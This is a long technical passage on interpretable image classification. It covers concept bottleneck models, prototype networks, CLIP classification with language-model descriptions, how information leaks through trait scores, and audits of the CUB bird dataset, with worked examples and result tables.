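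The standard collection with human labels is Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and for each photograph a crowdworker marked which of 312 attributes, such as wing colours and beak shapes, the bird had. Single marks are unreliable, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If more than half of the crows are marked as having black wings, every crow counts as black-winged. They also dropped attributes that held for fewer than ten species, which left 112. The vote removes differences within a species between males and females and between young and old birds.

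A trait score can be checked against human labels. The networks that Koh and colleagues trained got about 3 per cent of the trait labels wrong on new pictures. But labelling takes a lot of work, since 312 marks for every CUB photograph come to about 3.7 million. Four traits on 5,000 photographs of cats and dogs need only 20,000, which a small team can manage. In medicine the labels may already exist. The same researchers used 36,369 knee x-rays for which radiologists had graded signs of arthritis, such as bone spurs, and kept ten of these signs as traits.

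A language model can write a list without any labelling. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, the question "What are useful features for distinguishing a {category name} in a photo?" with the name of a class filled in. They added the first words of an answer, so that the model continued with a list of features. CLIP then compares the picture with each description, and the score of class $c$ for picture $x$ is the average

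$$\text{score}_c(x)=\frac{m_1+m_2+\dots+m_n}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of descriptions on the list for that class and $m_i$ measures how well the $i$-th of them fits the picture. If the three descriptions of a cat get 0.30, 0.28 and 0.26 and those of a dog get 0.24, 0.21 and 0.21, the averages are 0.28 and 0.22 and the answer is "cat". Averaging means that a class with ten descriptions has no advantage over a class with three, and that one hidden trait does not rule a class out. It also means that no trait can count against a class. A long muzzle can raise the score for "dog", but it cannot lower the score for "cat".

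With the smallest version of CLIP that Menon and Vondrick tried, using descriptions rather than class names alone raised accuracy from 58.5 to 63.0 per cent on ImageNet and from 79.9 to 83.5 per cent on Oxford-IIIT Pets, a collection of 37 breeds of cats and dogs. Across four versions of CLIP, the gain on CUB was between 0.4 and 1.8 points. Descriptions also help with things newer than CLIP's training data. A search using descriptions found every picture of the word game Wordle that the researchers had hidden among 50,000 others, while a search using the name alone found none.

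GPT-3 wrote its lists from the class names without seeing any pictures, and some of them contained mistakes. For "Vespa", which is a motor scooter in ImageNet, it described a wasp, because that is what the word means in Italian. For jackfruit, it included taste and smell, which a picture can't show. Somebody therefore has to check the lists before using them.

A less obvious problem is that Menon and Vondrick include the class name in every description they give CLIP, as in "cat, which has slit pupils". They do this because the meaning of a trait can depend on the class. A long tail on a mouse, for example, is shorter than a short tail on an elephant. They note that members of the class that lack the trait score lower. But part of the score still comes from the word "cat", so a high score is weaker evidence of slit pupils than it seems.

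ProtoPNet needs neither trait labels nor words. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, designed it to learn its prototypes from pictures that carry only a class label. The encoder turns a picture into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each with a vector $z$ of 128 to 512 numbers, and a prototype $p$ is a vector of the same length. The network measures the distance from the prototype to every cell and keeps the best match:

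$$g_p=\max_{z}\,\log\frac{\|z-p\|^2+1}{\|z-p\|^2+\epsilon}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If it is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6 and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. In one picture of a clay-coloured sparrow, the prototype for that species' head scored 3.954 and the prototype for the head of a Brewer's sparrow scored 1.447.

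Training has three stages. The first trains the encoder and the prototypes together, with a loss that pulls at least one patch of each picture towards a prototype of the picture's class and pushes all its patches away from the prototypes of other classes. During this stage, the head's weights stay fixed at 1 for a class's own prototypes and −0.5 for the rest. In the second stage, each prototype moves to the nearest patch from a training picture of its class, so that it represents part of a real photograph. The third stage retrains the head and drives the negative weights towards zero, which favours explanations of the form "this looks like a cat's ear" over "this does not look like a dog's ear".

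However, a prototype has no name, so the user has to guess what a match is based on. If the explanation shows the ear in the photograph next to an ear from the training pictures, the match may be based on the shape, the colour or the fur. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues point out in *CHiQPM* (2025) that people often cannot predict these similarities, because the network can learn its own measure of similarity.

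*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) also finds its traits in the pictures but names them afterwards. It starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an encoder's vectors down into thousands of simpler patterns, and an ordinary classifier that acts as a teacher. In each round, it takes the pictures on which the trait-based classifier differs most from the teacher, looks for regions that only the teacher uses, and adds the pattern from those regions that best accounts for the difference. On a set of ten everyday objects, it added a toothed chain in round 11, which helped identify chainsaws, and small spheres in round 15, which helped identify golf balls.

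Across six image collections, AnyBottle needed 145 traits on average and came within 0.4 points of the teacher's accuracy. Choosing patterns at random took 231 traits and lost 2.1 points. The classifier can stop early on easy pictures. Its confidence passed 90 per cent after two traits for a gorilla and three for a boxer dog, while one polar bear needed 14 traits to reach 95 per cent.

A program then proposes a name for each trait. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check the names, which is feasible for a few dozen traits but not for thousands. They also warn that the method copies its teacher's faults. If the teacher relies on collars, the list will probably include a collar trait, although a short list should make that trait easier to spot.

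### Training the scores and the head

The predicted class is $f(s(x))$, where $s$ turns the picture $x$ into trait scores and $f$ is the head. Almost any network can take this form if the builder resizes one layer to have one number per trait and adds a penalty to the training loss for every wrong trait score. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training $s$ and $f$.

In independent training, the network learns the scores from pictures with trait labels, and the head learns the class from the correct labels without ever receiving a predicted score. Sequential training starts with the scores as well, but then trains the head on the scores that the finished network produces. Joint training adjusts both parts at once by minimising

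$$\sum_i\Big[L_{\text{class}}\big(f(s(x_i)),y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{\text{trait}}\big(s_j(x_i),t_{ij}\big)\Big],$$

where $y_i$ is the correct class of picture $i$, $t_{ij}$ is the label for trait $j$ in that picture, and the two losses $L$ measure the errors. The number $\lambda$ sets how much a wrong trait score matters compared with a wrong class. As $\lambda$ approaches 0 the result is an ordinary network, and very large values lead back to sequential training.

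Suppose the whisker score often misses whiskers in blurred photographs. An independently trained head will rely on the score too much, because it learned from labels without such misses. A sequentially trained head can learn to give whiskers less weight. Joint training can change the score itself, for instance by raising it for a blurred cat whose whiskers nobody could see. This makes the classifier more accurate, but the score no longer measures only whiskers. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) found this leakage by training models with a single trait. The jointly trained model made far fewer errors than would be possible from the trait's true value alone.

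On CUB the error was 24.0 per cent with independent training, 24.3 with sequential and 19.9 with joint, against 17.5 for an ordinary network. Joint training recovered most of the lost accuracy, with $\lambda$ at only 0.01. On the knee x-rays, where the task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3, the sequential and joint models had a lower typical error (0.418) than the ordinary network (0.441). With a quarter of the data, the sequential model did about as well as the ordinary network did with all of it.

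According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), independent training keeps the traits closest to their human meaning, and sequential training is a compromise that avoids the mismatch between perfect labels and imperfect scores. Either is safer than joint training for a classifier whose explanations people will check, even if accuracy is four points lower. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a further penalty against leakage, which is meant to make this trade-off unnecessary. On CUB, the penalty raised class accuracy above all the baselines, and the trait scores were about as accurate as before or better.

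The shape of the network matters as well. Many recent models compute the trait scores by multiplying the encoder's vector $h$ by a table of weights $W_s$, and then compute the class by multiplying the scores by a second table $W_f$. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that the two steps collapse into one:

$$W_f(W_s h)=(W_fW_s)h=Wh.$$

With enough traits, $W$ can be any table that a classifier without traits might have used, so the list of traits doesn't restrict the decision. Such a model stays accurate even if its "traits" are random strings of letters. Computing the scores in two layers with a ReLU between them fixes this by preventing the tables from merging.

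Building the traits into a network also makes trait predictions more accurate than looking for the traits afterwards. Koh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the CUB traits from the internal vectors of an ordinary network that was already trained, much as TCAV does. These classifiers got 9.3 per cent of the traits wrong, about three times as many as the concept bottleneck models. Even with accurate classifiers of this kind, a user would not know how to change one trait inside the network without changing the others.

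### Correcting a trait

A concept bottleneck model does allow such a change. Suppose a dog looks straight into the camera, so its muzzle appears short. The four-trait classifier finds long whiskers and a collar but neither slit pupils nor a long muzzle, and its total of $2-1=1$ means "cat". The user sees in the printout that the program missed the long muzzle, changes that score from 0 to 1, and gets $2-4-1=-3$, which means "dog". Such a change can also show how firm an answer is. Removing slit pupils from the traits found in the daylight photograph of the cat lowers the total from 5 to 1, but the answer remains "cat".

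Papers call correcting a trait's score an intervention. It shows how the classifier's head uses a trait such as a muzzle, but not how that trait relates to the class in real animals. It is useful because a user may recognise a trait without knowing the class. Most people can report the colour of a bird's wing, for example, though few can name its species.

Koh and colleagues simulated a user who always knows each trait's correct value. Correcting two traits of a knee x-ray reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. For the birds, each answer corrected a group of related traits, such as all those for wing colour, and accuracy rose substantially after several answers. They call the bird results optimistic because real experts make mistakes and birds of one species do not all look the same.

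*Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested corrections from helpers of differing reliability on an artificial task with pictures of robots. The concept bottleneck model was 84.5 per cent accurate on its own. When helpers corrected at most one uncertain trait per robot, accuracy rose to 91.8 per cent with perfect answers and 88.6 per cent with an expert's, but fell to 83.9 per cent with a language model's. When the expert corrected every uncertain trait, accuracy was 86.0 per cent, lower than with at most one correction. A system that invites corrections should therefore ask about few traits, and only those on which the user is more reliable than the network.

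How well a correction works also depends on how the model was trained. Corrections help independently trained heads most, because these heads learned from correct labels, which are what a correction supplies. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes joint training as a trade-off that raises initial accuracy but makes corrections less effective. In an x-ray model that Koh and colleagues had trained jointly with a very small $\lambda$, replacing the scores with the true values even increased the error slightly.

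Correcting a trait can also be difficult in practice, because many heads take raw scores with no fixed maximum, so no particular number corresponds to "present". For their sequential and joint bird models, Koh and colleagues set a trait to the 95th percentile of its training scores if it was present and to the 5th if it was absent. When the head took probabilities between 0 and 1 instead, corrections were simpler and more effective, but the joint model's error rose from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent.

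Some faults are visible in the trait scores for a single image. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a picture that the model labelled "barbershop" because of a high score for "a sign that says barbershop", although no such sign was visible. Setting that score to zero corrected the label.

Other faults affect a whole class, and fixing them means editing the class's list of traits. GPT-3's description of a wedding had the groom in a tuxedo, so Menon and Vondrick's classifier did poorly on weddings from other cultures. After they added alternatives such as a dashiki, worn in parts of West Africa, and a kimono, accuracy on those weddings rose significantly without retraining. Setting the collar's weight to 0 is the same kind of repair.

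### Richer scores and other heads

A single number per trait discards much of what the encoder found, and the loss is greatest when the list is short. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, therefore represent each trait by a vector. For slit pupils, the network computes one vector $v^+$ for "present" and another, $v^-$, for "absent", both from the picture, and estimates from the two together the probability $p$ that the trait is there. The head receives the mixture

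$$v=p\,v^+ + (1-p)\,v^-.$$

With $v^+=(2,1)$, $v^-=(-1,0)$ and $p=0.9$, the mixture is $(1.7,\,0.9)$. If a user reports that the pupils are round, $p$ becomes 0 and the head receives $(-1,0)$. Training replaces the estimated probability with the true label a quarter of the time so that the head learns to handle such changes.

The vectors help most when the traits alone cannot determine the class. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used six traits to distinguish 256 classes. Their model was about 5 points more accurate than an ordinary network without traits.

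This accuracy comes with a drawback, because $v^+$ and $v^-$ depend on the whole picture and can carry information unrelated to the trait. Birds of the same species had similar vectors for "has white wings". Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues regard this as meaningful structure, but it also lets the head predict the species from a vector labelled "white wings". The model may print "white wings: 0.9" for two pictures even though the trait contributes differently to each decision.

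The evidence on corrections is mixed. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that their models responded strongly to correct values and also tolerated a few wrong ones, perhaps because even the wrong vector carries information about the class. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports that on CUB, concept embedding models gained less from true trait values than plain concept bottleneck models did. Both findings may arise because the vectors carry information about the class anyway, which would weaken the effect of a user's mistakes and corrections alike.

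The head can also be a decision tree or a logical rule. A decision tree for cats and dogs might first check for a long muzzle and answer "dog" if it finds one. Otherwise it would check for slit pupils, and if there were none, it would check for whiskers. For the daylight photograph it would print "no long muzzle, slit pupils, therefore cat". A logical rule might be "slit pupils and long whiskers and no long muzzle means cat, and anything else means dog".

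Both sound more like an ordinary reason than a sum does, but a strict rule cannot balance one trait against another. If a collarless cat in a dim room has oval pupils, long whiskers and a short muzzle, the rule classifies it as a "dog", while the weighted sum gives it 2 points and classifies it as a "cat".

Trees also become hard to read as they grow. ProtoTree, a relative of ProtoPNet, decides at each fork by the image's similarity to a prototype, and Norrenbrock and colleagues say it is debatable whether a very deep tree is interpretable. Their model, CHiQPM, still uses a sum, but with only a few features. It assigns each class five equally weighted features from a shared set of 50 and picks the class whose features have the highest total. It chooses the features so that similar classes often differ in only one. In a version with three features per class, the shiny cowbird and the bronzed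 cowbird shared two, and the bronzed cowbird's third feature responded to its red eye. However, the network learns these features without trait labels, so a person still has to work out what each one detects.

### Accuracy compared with ordinary classifiers

The table shows the percentage of pictures that each system classified correctly. The percentages are comparable only within a row, because the rows use different networks and collections. One system in the table, *COMiX* (Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues, 2025), works entirely by comparison with training pictures. It matches features of a new picture with the training pictures that are most similar in each feature, then classifies the new picture by a vote among their labels. In one example, seven of the matched pictures showed Bombay cats and one showed a boxer dog, so the system chose Bombay cat.

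| System | Pictures | With traits or prototypes | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, joint training | CUB | 80.1 | 82.5 |
| Chen and colleagues, ResNet-34 | CUB, cropped to the bird | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| Sivaprasad and colleagues | Oxford-IIIT Pets | 87.7 | 90.3 |
| Norrenbrock and colleagues | CUB | 85.3 | 86.6 |
| Norrenbrock and colleagues | ImageNet | 75.3 | 76.1 |
| Tapli and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 100 ImageNet classes | 85.5 | 91.3 |
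| Tapli and colleagues, Perception Encoder | 100 ImageNet classes | 96.1 | 96.6 |
| Tapli and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Places365 (scenes) | 35.4 | 47.3 |

The loss of accuracy depends heavily on which models the classifier is built from. With a ResNet-50 encoder, Tapli and colleagues' classifier lost almost 6 points on the ImageNet classes when the model SAIL supplied the target trait scores, but only 1.2 when SigLIP did. With SigLIP and the much stronger Perception Encoder, the loss fell to 0.4. ProtoPNet was more accurate than the ordinary network when both used the older VGG-19, with 78.0 per cent against 75.1.

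Part of the recent progress comes from distillation, which trains the head to match an ordinary classifier's scores as well as the correct labels. Tapli and colleagues gained about 3 points on the ImageNet classes this way, but less on scenes, where a gap of 12 points remained. GPT-3 wrote the scene traits from the class names, and scenes may be harder than objects to describe in a list of traits.

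These results support Rudin's view that an interpretable model need not be much less accurate, at least for pictures of single objects. They don't show that the traits mean what their names suggest. CHiQPM and AnyBottle come close to ordinary accuracy with features the network learned on its own, and Tapli and colleagues say their distilled models still need checking for leakage.

Traits can also make a classifier more accurate when new pictures differ from the training pictures. Koh and colleagues cut the CUB birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of background, such as a forest path for every black-billed cuckoo. For the test they shuffled the backgrounds, so the cuckoos might appear in a coffee shop. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7 per cent of the birds, and the jointly trained concept bottleneck model 48.2 per cent. Many species share a trait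 such as black wings, so in training the trait appeared against many backgrounds and the concept bottleneck model was less likely to associate it with any of them. The researchers do not expect every list of traits to help. A list that includes "collar" would not help a cat-or-dog classifier if the cats in the new pictures wore collars more often.

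## Checking that the traits mean what they say

The builder of a concept bottleneck model names each trait score, but the name doesn't guarantee what the score measures. The score called "slit pupils" may depend on the animal's collar instead of its pupils, or it may depend on the pupils but also carry unrelated information about the class. This extra information is called leakage, whether it passes through the trait scores or around them. High accuracy doesn't rule out either fault, because both can make a classifier more accurate.

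### How a score can carry more than its trait

Suppose a classifier has to name a cat's breed, and both breeds on its list, Siamese and Bengal, have slit pupils in daylight. The slit-pupil score is always 0.91 for a Siamese and 0.97 for a Bengal. As statements about pupils, both scores mean "yes". But a head that computes

$$100\cdot(\text{slit-pupil score})-94$$

gets −3 for every Siamese and +3 for every Bengal, so it can tell the breeds apart by the decimals. The printed reason, "slit pupils", is true of both breeds and cannot explain the choice between them.

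Joint training rewards this. When a trait is present, its loss is usually the negative logarithm of its score, which is 0.09 for a score of 0.91 and 0.03 for 0.97. With the trait-loss weight of 0.01 that Koh and colleagues used for birds, lowering the score for every Siamese adds about 0.0006 to the loss on each Siamese picture, but it lets the class loss fall from 0.69, the value for guessing between two equally common breeds, to 0.05. Independent and sequential training remove this reward but don't prevent the network from encoding extra information. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that the part of the network reserved for one trait could encode the entire picture and still meet the training objective, as long as the trait can be predicted from it.

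The exact definition uses mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which is the number of bits by which knowing $A$ reduces the uncertainty about $B$. If $T$ is the true trait, $S$ its score and $Y$ the class, then the score leaks information about the class when

$$I(S;Y)>I(T;Y).$$

In the example, all the cats have slit pupils, so the true trait gives no information about the breed. The score gives one bit if the breeds are equally common. A score can also leak information about another trait, for instance if the slit-pupil score depends partly on the whiskers.

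These quantities are too hard to compute for a real network, so Almudévar and colleagues estimate them. They choose a fact about the picture that the trait list omits. They then train one small network to predict it from the true traits, and another to predict it from the true traits and the model's internal trait scores. They measure the leak as how much better the second network predicts the fact, as a share of the total uncertainty about it.

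One test used MPI3D, a collection of pictures that differ in a few known factors. The task was to name an object's shape, and the trait list left out a factor called "horizontal axis". A concept bottleneck model's scores removed 28.1 per cent of the uncertainty about this factor. The figure was 43.2 per cent for a concept embedding model, which represents each trait by a vector, and 35.0 per cent for an ordinary network without traits. The concept bottleneck model named the shape correctly in 99.9 per cent of pictures. Two variants whose head receives only the predicted traits were correct in only 24.2 per cent, so most of the accuracy came from information that the traits do not express.

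### Random words and shuffled names

A simple first test is to replace the trait descriptions with nonsense. Menon and Vondrick had made CLIP more accurate by adding descriptions from GPT-3 to the class names. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested whether the improvement came from the meaning of the descriptions. Their method, WaffleCLIP, keeps the class name and replaces each description with random words, such as "foot loud", or random characters, such as "jmhj, !J#m". Each class gets 30 of these strings, and CLIP averages their similarities to the image, as it did with the GPT-3 descriptions.

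Across eight image datasets, a small version of CLIP was 57.34 per cent accurate without descriptions, 58.56 per cent with GPT-3's descriptions and 58.57 per cent with random strings. With two other versions of CLIP, GPT-3's descriptions beat random strings by 0.2 and 0.6 percentage points. Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging, because many phrases containing the word "cat" give a steadier estimate of the class than one phrase does. When they used only the best-matching description for each class, accuracy across eleven datasets fell from 56.05 to 54.74 per cent, slightly below CLIP without descriptions.

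GPT-3's descriptions still changed more individual answers than the random strings did, and combining both kinds gave better results than random strings alone. But a builder who uses descriptions should attribute to their meaning only the improvement over random strings, which was close to zero here.

Another test shuffles the names of the traits and leaves the rest of the classifier unchanged. In the four-trait classifier from the previous section, the daylight photograph of the cat gets $4+2-0-1=5$ points. If the labels "slit pupils" and "long muzzle" are swapped, each score enters the head under the other's name, the total becomes $0+2-4-1=-3$, and the answer becomes "dog". If a classifier decides by the named traits, shuffling should reduce its accuracy to about chance, or below chance if the swap reverses the evidence, whereas if its accuracy barely changes, the names contribute little.

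The test fails if the classifier can find the right class without using the traits. Roth and colleagues swapped whole lists of GPT-3 descriptions between classes, so that a cat might be described as "a cat, which has a long muzzle". Accuracy fell from 58.56 to 55.03 per cent, below plain CLIP but far above chance, because every description still contained the correct class name. On the dataset of cat and dog breeds, the wrong descriptions lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. A proper test therefore has to remove the class names first.

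The test also has to keep the head fixed, because a head retrained after the shuffle learns the new order. Retraining can even make up for meaningless traits, as with the random strings in the previous section. Suppose an encoder's vector has two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and we define two meaningless "traits" as $p=a+b$ and $q=a-b$. The head can recover $a=(p+q)/2$ and $b=(p-q)/2$ and classify exactly as an ordinary head would. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version. If the encoder's vectors lie in a flat space of $m$ dimensions and the original head is linear, then $m$ or more random traits allow a head to reproduce the original answers exactly. The number $m$ may be much smaller than the length of the vector, so even a short list of traits offers only limited protection. A trained head therefore needs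 a control that uses the same number of random traits.

Schmalwasser and colleagues also identify two ways trait scores go wrong when a builder adds them to a finished encoder. First, the pictures used to teach a trait may differ from those the image classifier will receive. For example, a slit-pupil score learned from close-ups of eyes may fail on whole animals. To check for this, the builder trains a simple classifier to tell the two sets of pictures apart. If it succeeds, the trait score may be unreliable. Second, a vision-language model that supplies the trait labels may make consistent mistakes, such as always reporting "sky" and "clouds" together. Unlike random mistakes, which can cancel out in training, these become part of what the score measures.

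### An audit of the bird pictures

Much of the evidence for concept bottleneck models comes from CUB, in which Koh and colleagues gave all pictures of a species the same 112 trait labels. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared these species-level labels with the original labels for each picture. The two sets agreed on about 82 per cent of picture-trait pairs. Agreement rose to only 84 per cent when the comparison was limited to the judgements the annotators were most certain of, about 55 per cent of the total.

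Some of the disagreement comes from traits that a picture doesn't show, because the species label gives a leg colour even if the legs are out of view. The majority vote also removes variation within a species, and in about 65 per cent of the disagreements the annotator saw a trait that the species label marks as absent. Annotators made mistakes too, because only one person labelled each picture. One annotator recorded body and tail traits for a photograph that shows only the bird's head.

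This changes how to interpret the low error, about 3 per cent, of Koh and colleagues' networks on the trait labels. A network that detected only the traits visible in each picture would disagree with these species-level labels far more often. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a network can match the labels so closely only by recognising the species and filling in its typical traits. A good network could exceed 82 per cent by avoiding some of the annotators' mistakes, but it could plausibly reach 97 per cent from the pictures alone only if those mistakes explained most of the annotators' disagreement with the species-level labels.

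To find out how much the traits reveal about the species, Saralajew and colleagues next trained several kinds of classifier on each picture's true trait labels, without the picture itself. The best one, a small neural network, identified 37.5 per cent of the birds. Chance is 0.5 per cent, so the traits are informative, but reported accuracies for concept bottleneck models are commonly above 70 per cent. A model can legitimately do somewhat better than 37.5 per cent, because pictures show shades and degrees that yes-or-no labels lose. Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5 per cent as a reference point, and any accuracy far above it needs an explanation.

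The model might bypass its trait scores. To test this, each model was frozen and a probe, a simple classifier, was trained to predict the species from the trait scores alone. If the model is much more accurate than the probe, it probably uses information that the scores don't contain. A second probe received the scores rounded to 0 or 1, which shows how much information the decimals carry. The table gives the percentage of birds identified.

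| Model | Labels used in training | Model's own answer | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | Species | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| Concept embedding | Species | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 |
| Concept bottleneck | Single pictures | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 |
| Concept embedding | Single pictures | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 |

The concept embedding model loses 7 points in one case and 15 in the other, so its printed scores do not account for all its answers. The missing information is in its vectors, since a probe that received them reached 75.0 and 68.6 per cent, close to the model's own accuracy. This result also shows that a simple probe is strong enough for the task. The gap for the concept bottleneck model is smaller and harder to interpret, because some of it could arise just from training the model's head together with the encoder and the probe afterwards.

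Rounding matters most when each picture has its own labels. When the labels are set per species, rounding removes almost no leaked information, because the combination of 112 yes-or-no answers already identifies the species. The example of 0.91 and 0.97 therefore shows only one way information can leak. A network that first recognises the species can also reveal it through answers of exactly 0 or 1.

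To find where information about the species enters the scores, Saralajew and colleagues built a series of models that differed in how much of the picture each score could depend on. In an ordinary ResNet-50, every score can depend on most or all of the picture. BagNet computes each score from a small square patch of fixed size. A probe identified 72 per cent of the birds from the ResNet-50 scores. From the BagNet scores, it identified 43 per cent with patches 33 pixels wide, 32 per cent with 17 pixels, and 16 per cent with 9 pixels. Most of the information about the species had therefore come from outside a local patch.

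Training to predict species as well as traits increased the leak, even in a model with local patches. When the 33-pixel model learned the two together, the probe's accuracy at identifying species from the trait scores rose from 43 to 55 per cent, while the accuracy of the trait scores fell from 90.4 to 70.6 per cent.

Many models compute a score by multiplying the internal vector by a set of weights, so a longer vector can also raise many scores at once, whatever traits the picture shows. In one standard model, fixing the lengths of both the vector and the weights cut species accuracy from 39.8 to 3.4 per cent. Saralajew and colleagues do not claim that these results divide the accuracy exactly among causes, partly because changing the encoder changes more than the patch size.

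### Whether a score follows the right part of the picture

A trait score that depends on a small patch can still depend on the wrong patch. This is easy to test in the 33-pixel model because each trait score comes from the single best-matching patch. Saralajew and colleagues measured the distance from the centre of that patch to the body part the trait describes, whose position CUB records for every picture. They counted a hit if the distance was less than about 34 pixels in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. They tested only traits that were present, visible and correctly predicted.

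| Body part | Hits after training on species labels | Hits after training on picture labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

When trained on trait labels assigned by species, the model predicted wing, body and tail traits mainly from the bird's head. The head is the best clue to the species, and the species determines all 112 labels. Similarly, a cat classifier's "retractable claws" score could depend on the face. It would be right for nearly every cat and would stay high even when the paws were out of view. Training on labels for individual pictures reduced the reliance on the head, but the model still didn't learn to find tails and legs.

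Occlusion tests work for any model, including those without local patches. The experimenter blurs the part that a trait describes and measures how far the trait's score falls. Blurring can also lower a score by making the picture look strange, so the experimenter repeats the test on a random area and on an unrelated part. For example, blurring the eyes should lower the slit-pupil score noticeably, but blurring a random patch of fur, a paw or the collar should have little effect.

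Saralajew and colleagues ran the test on the 33-pixel model and on a concept embedding model, both trained on species labels. The table shows the average fall in the trait score.

| Blurred area | 33-pixel model (scores from −1 to 1) | Concept embedding model (scores from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The trait's own part | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| An unrelated part | 0.284 | 0.031 |
| A random area | 0.082 | 0.017 |

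The two columns use different scales, so 0.437 against 0.034 does not mean that one model is thirteen times as sensitive. Halving the first column wouldn't make them comparable either. The second model's scores are probabilities, which change little near 0 and 1. If the underlying number falls from 6 to 4, the probability only falls from 0.998 to 0.982. The encoders, the picture cropping and the tested picture-trait pairs also differed.

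Values within a column can be compared. In the concept embedding model, blurring the part a trait describes lowered the trait's score hardly more than blurring an unrelated part. Yet blurring the described part changed the predicted species in 19.4 per cent of cases, so the part affected the answer with little effect on the score meant to represent it. A user who read only the scores would not know why the answer had changed. In the 33-pixel model, blurring a part did lower the scores of its traits, but by much more for head parts (0.755) than for other parts (0.135).

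Earlier experiments that Saralajew and colleagues cite had similar results. In one, masking either the relevant region or an irrelevant one changed trait accuracy by at most 3.5 points. In another, trait scores kept 87 to 90 per cent of their value after the experimenters deleted the region the trait describes. All these results concern particular models, and the audit covers only birds, but they are reason enough to run the test on any new classifier before trusting its trait names, especially as the test needs no access to the network's internal numbers.

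### Whether leakage is always harmful

Almudévar and colleagues regard leakage as a breach of the bottleneck. If the slit-pupil score also encodes the coat pattern, no statement about pupils can fully explain the score. A user who corrects the score also changes the coat information the head receives, and nobody can tell which change altered the answer.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) replies in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is necessary because trait lists are rarely complete. If a list omits scales, for example, a classifier cannot reliably recognise reptiles unless it gets the missing information elsewhere, however well it scores the other traits. To measure the effect of leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga cut the CUB list from 112 traits to 22. A concept bottleneck model with an independently trained head then identified 47.6 per cent of the birds. A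 hybrid model, whose head also received 500 unnamed numbers from the encoder, identified 73.3 per cent. The hybrid's trait scores separated pictures with and without a trait almost as well as the bottleneck model's did.

On this view, leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. Let $X$ be the picture, $Y$ the class, $T$ the true traits, $S$ their scores and $R$ the unnamed numbers, and let $-i$ mean "all except trait $i$". For a hybrid model, the conditions are

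$$I(Y;R\mid T)\approx I(Y;X\mid T),$$
$$I(Y;S_i\mid R,S_{-i})\approx I(Y;T_i\mid T_{-i}).$$

The upper line requires the unnamed numbers, $R$, to contain all the information in the picture about the class that the traits don't cover. The lower line requires each trait's own contribution to stay in its score, which is the number a user can correct. In a breed classifier with no trait for coats, information about the coat pattern would belong in $R$, and information about the pupils would belong in the slit-pupil score.

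Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training loss to encourage this division. A program replaces all the trait scores with their true values and penalises the model if it still gets the class wrong. The head then has to learn to use corrected traits, and the unnamed numbers have to supply what the traits lack. Corrections raised the accuracy of a large hybrid model trained with this loss, but the model made little use of them when trained without it.

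With the additional loss, the head's weights also became more like those of the concept bottleneck model. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the two models' five largest weights for each species and found that, on average, 4.31 of the five belonged to the same traits. Two bottleneck models with different random starting points shared 4.45, while a hybrid trained without the additional loss shared only 2.01 with the bottleneck model. By the usual measures, then, the hybrid trained with the loss, though leaky, was as interpretable as the bottleneck model and much more accurate.

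But these measures do not show how much of a particular decision came from the unnamed numbers. The difference of almost 26 points means that, for at least a quarter of the birds, the hybrid was right where the strict model was wrong. The hybrid's 22 traits cannot fully explain those answers. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a partial explanation is still useful and that no model can explain a class completely with an incomplete list. That is true of the class, but the strict model's printout contains everything its head used, even when the answer is wrong, which is a real advantage for somebody checking faithfulness.

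In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, overturned the claim that the two conditions are enough. They proved that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even if one condition holds exactly and the other almost exactly.

Suppose, for example, that dogs differ from cats only in having a long muzzle, and that the muzzle score is always reversed when the animal faces the camera. An unnamed number records whether the animal is facing the camera. The head learns to reverse the muzzle score in those pictures, so every answer is correct. A user then looks at a dog that faces the camera and corrects its muzzle score from 0 to 1. The unnamed number hasn't changed, so the head reverses the corrected score and answers "cat". Both conditions hold, since the score and the unnamed number together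 contain exactly the right information, but neither condition covers what the head does when a user changes one and not the other.

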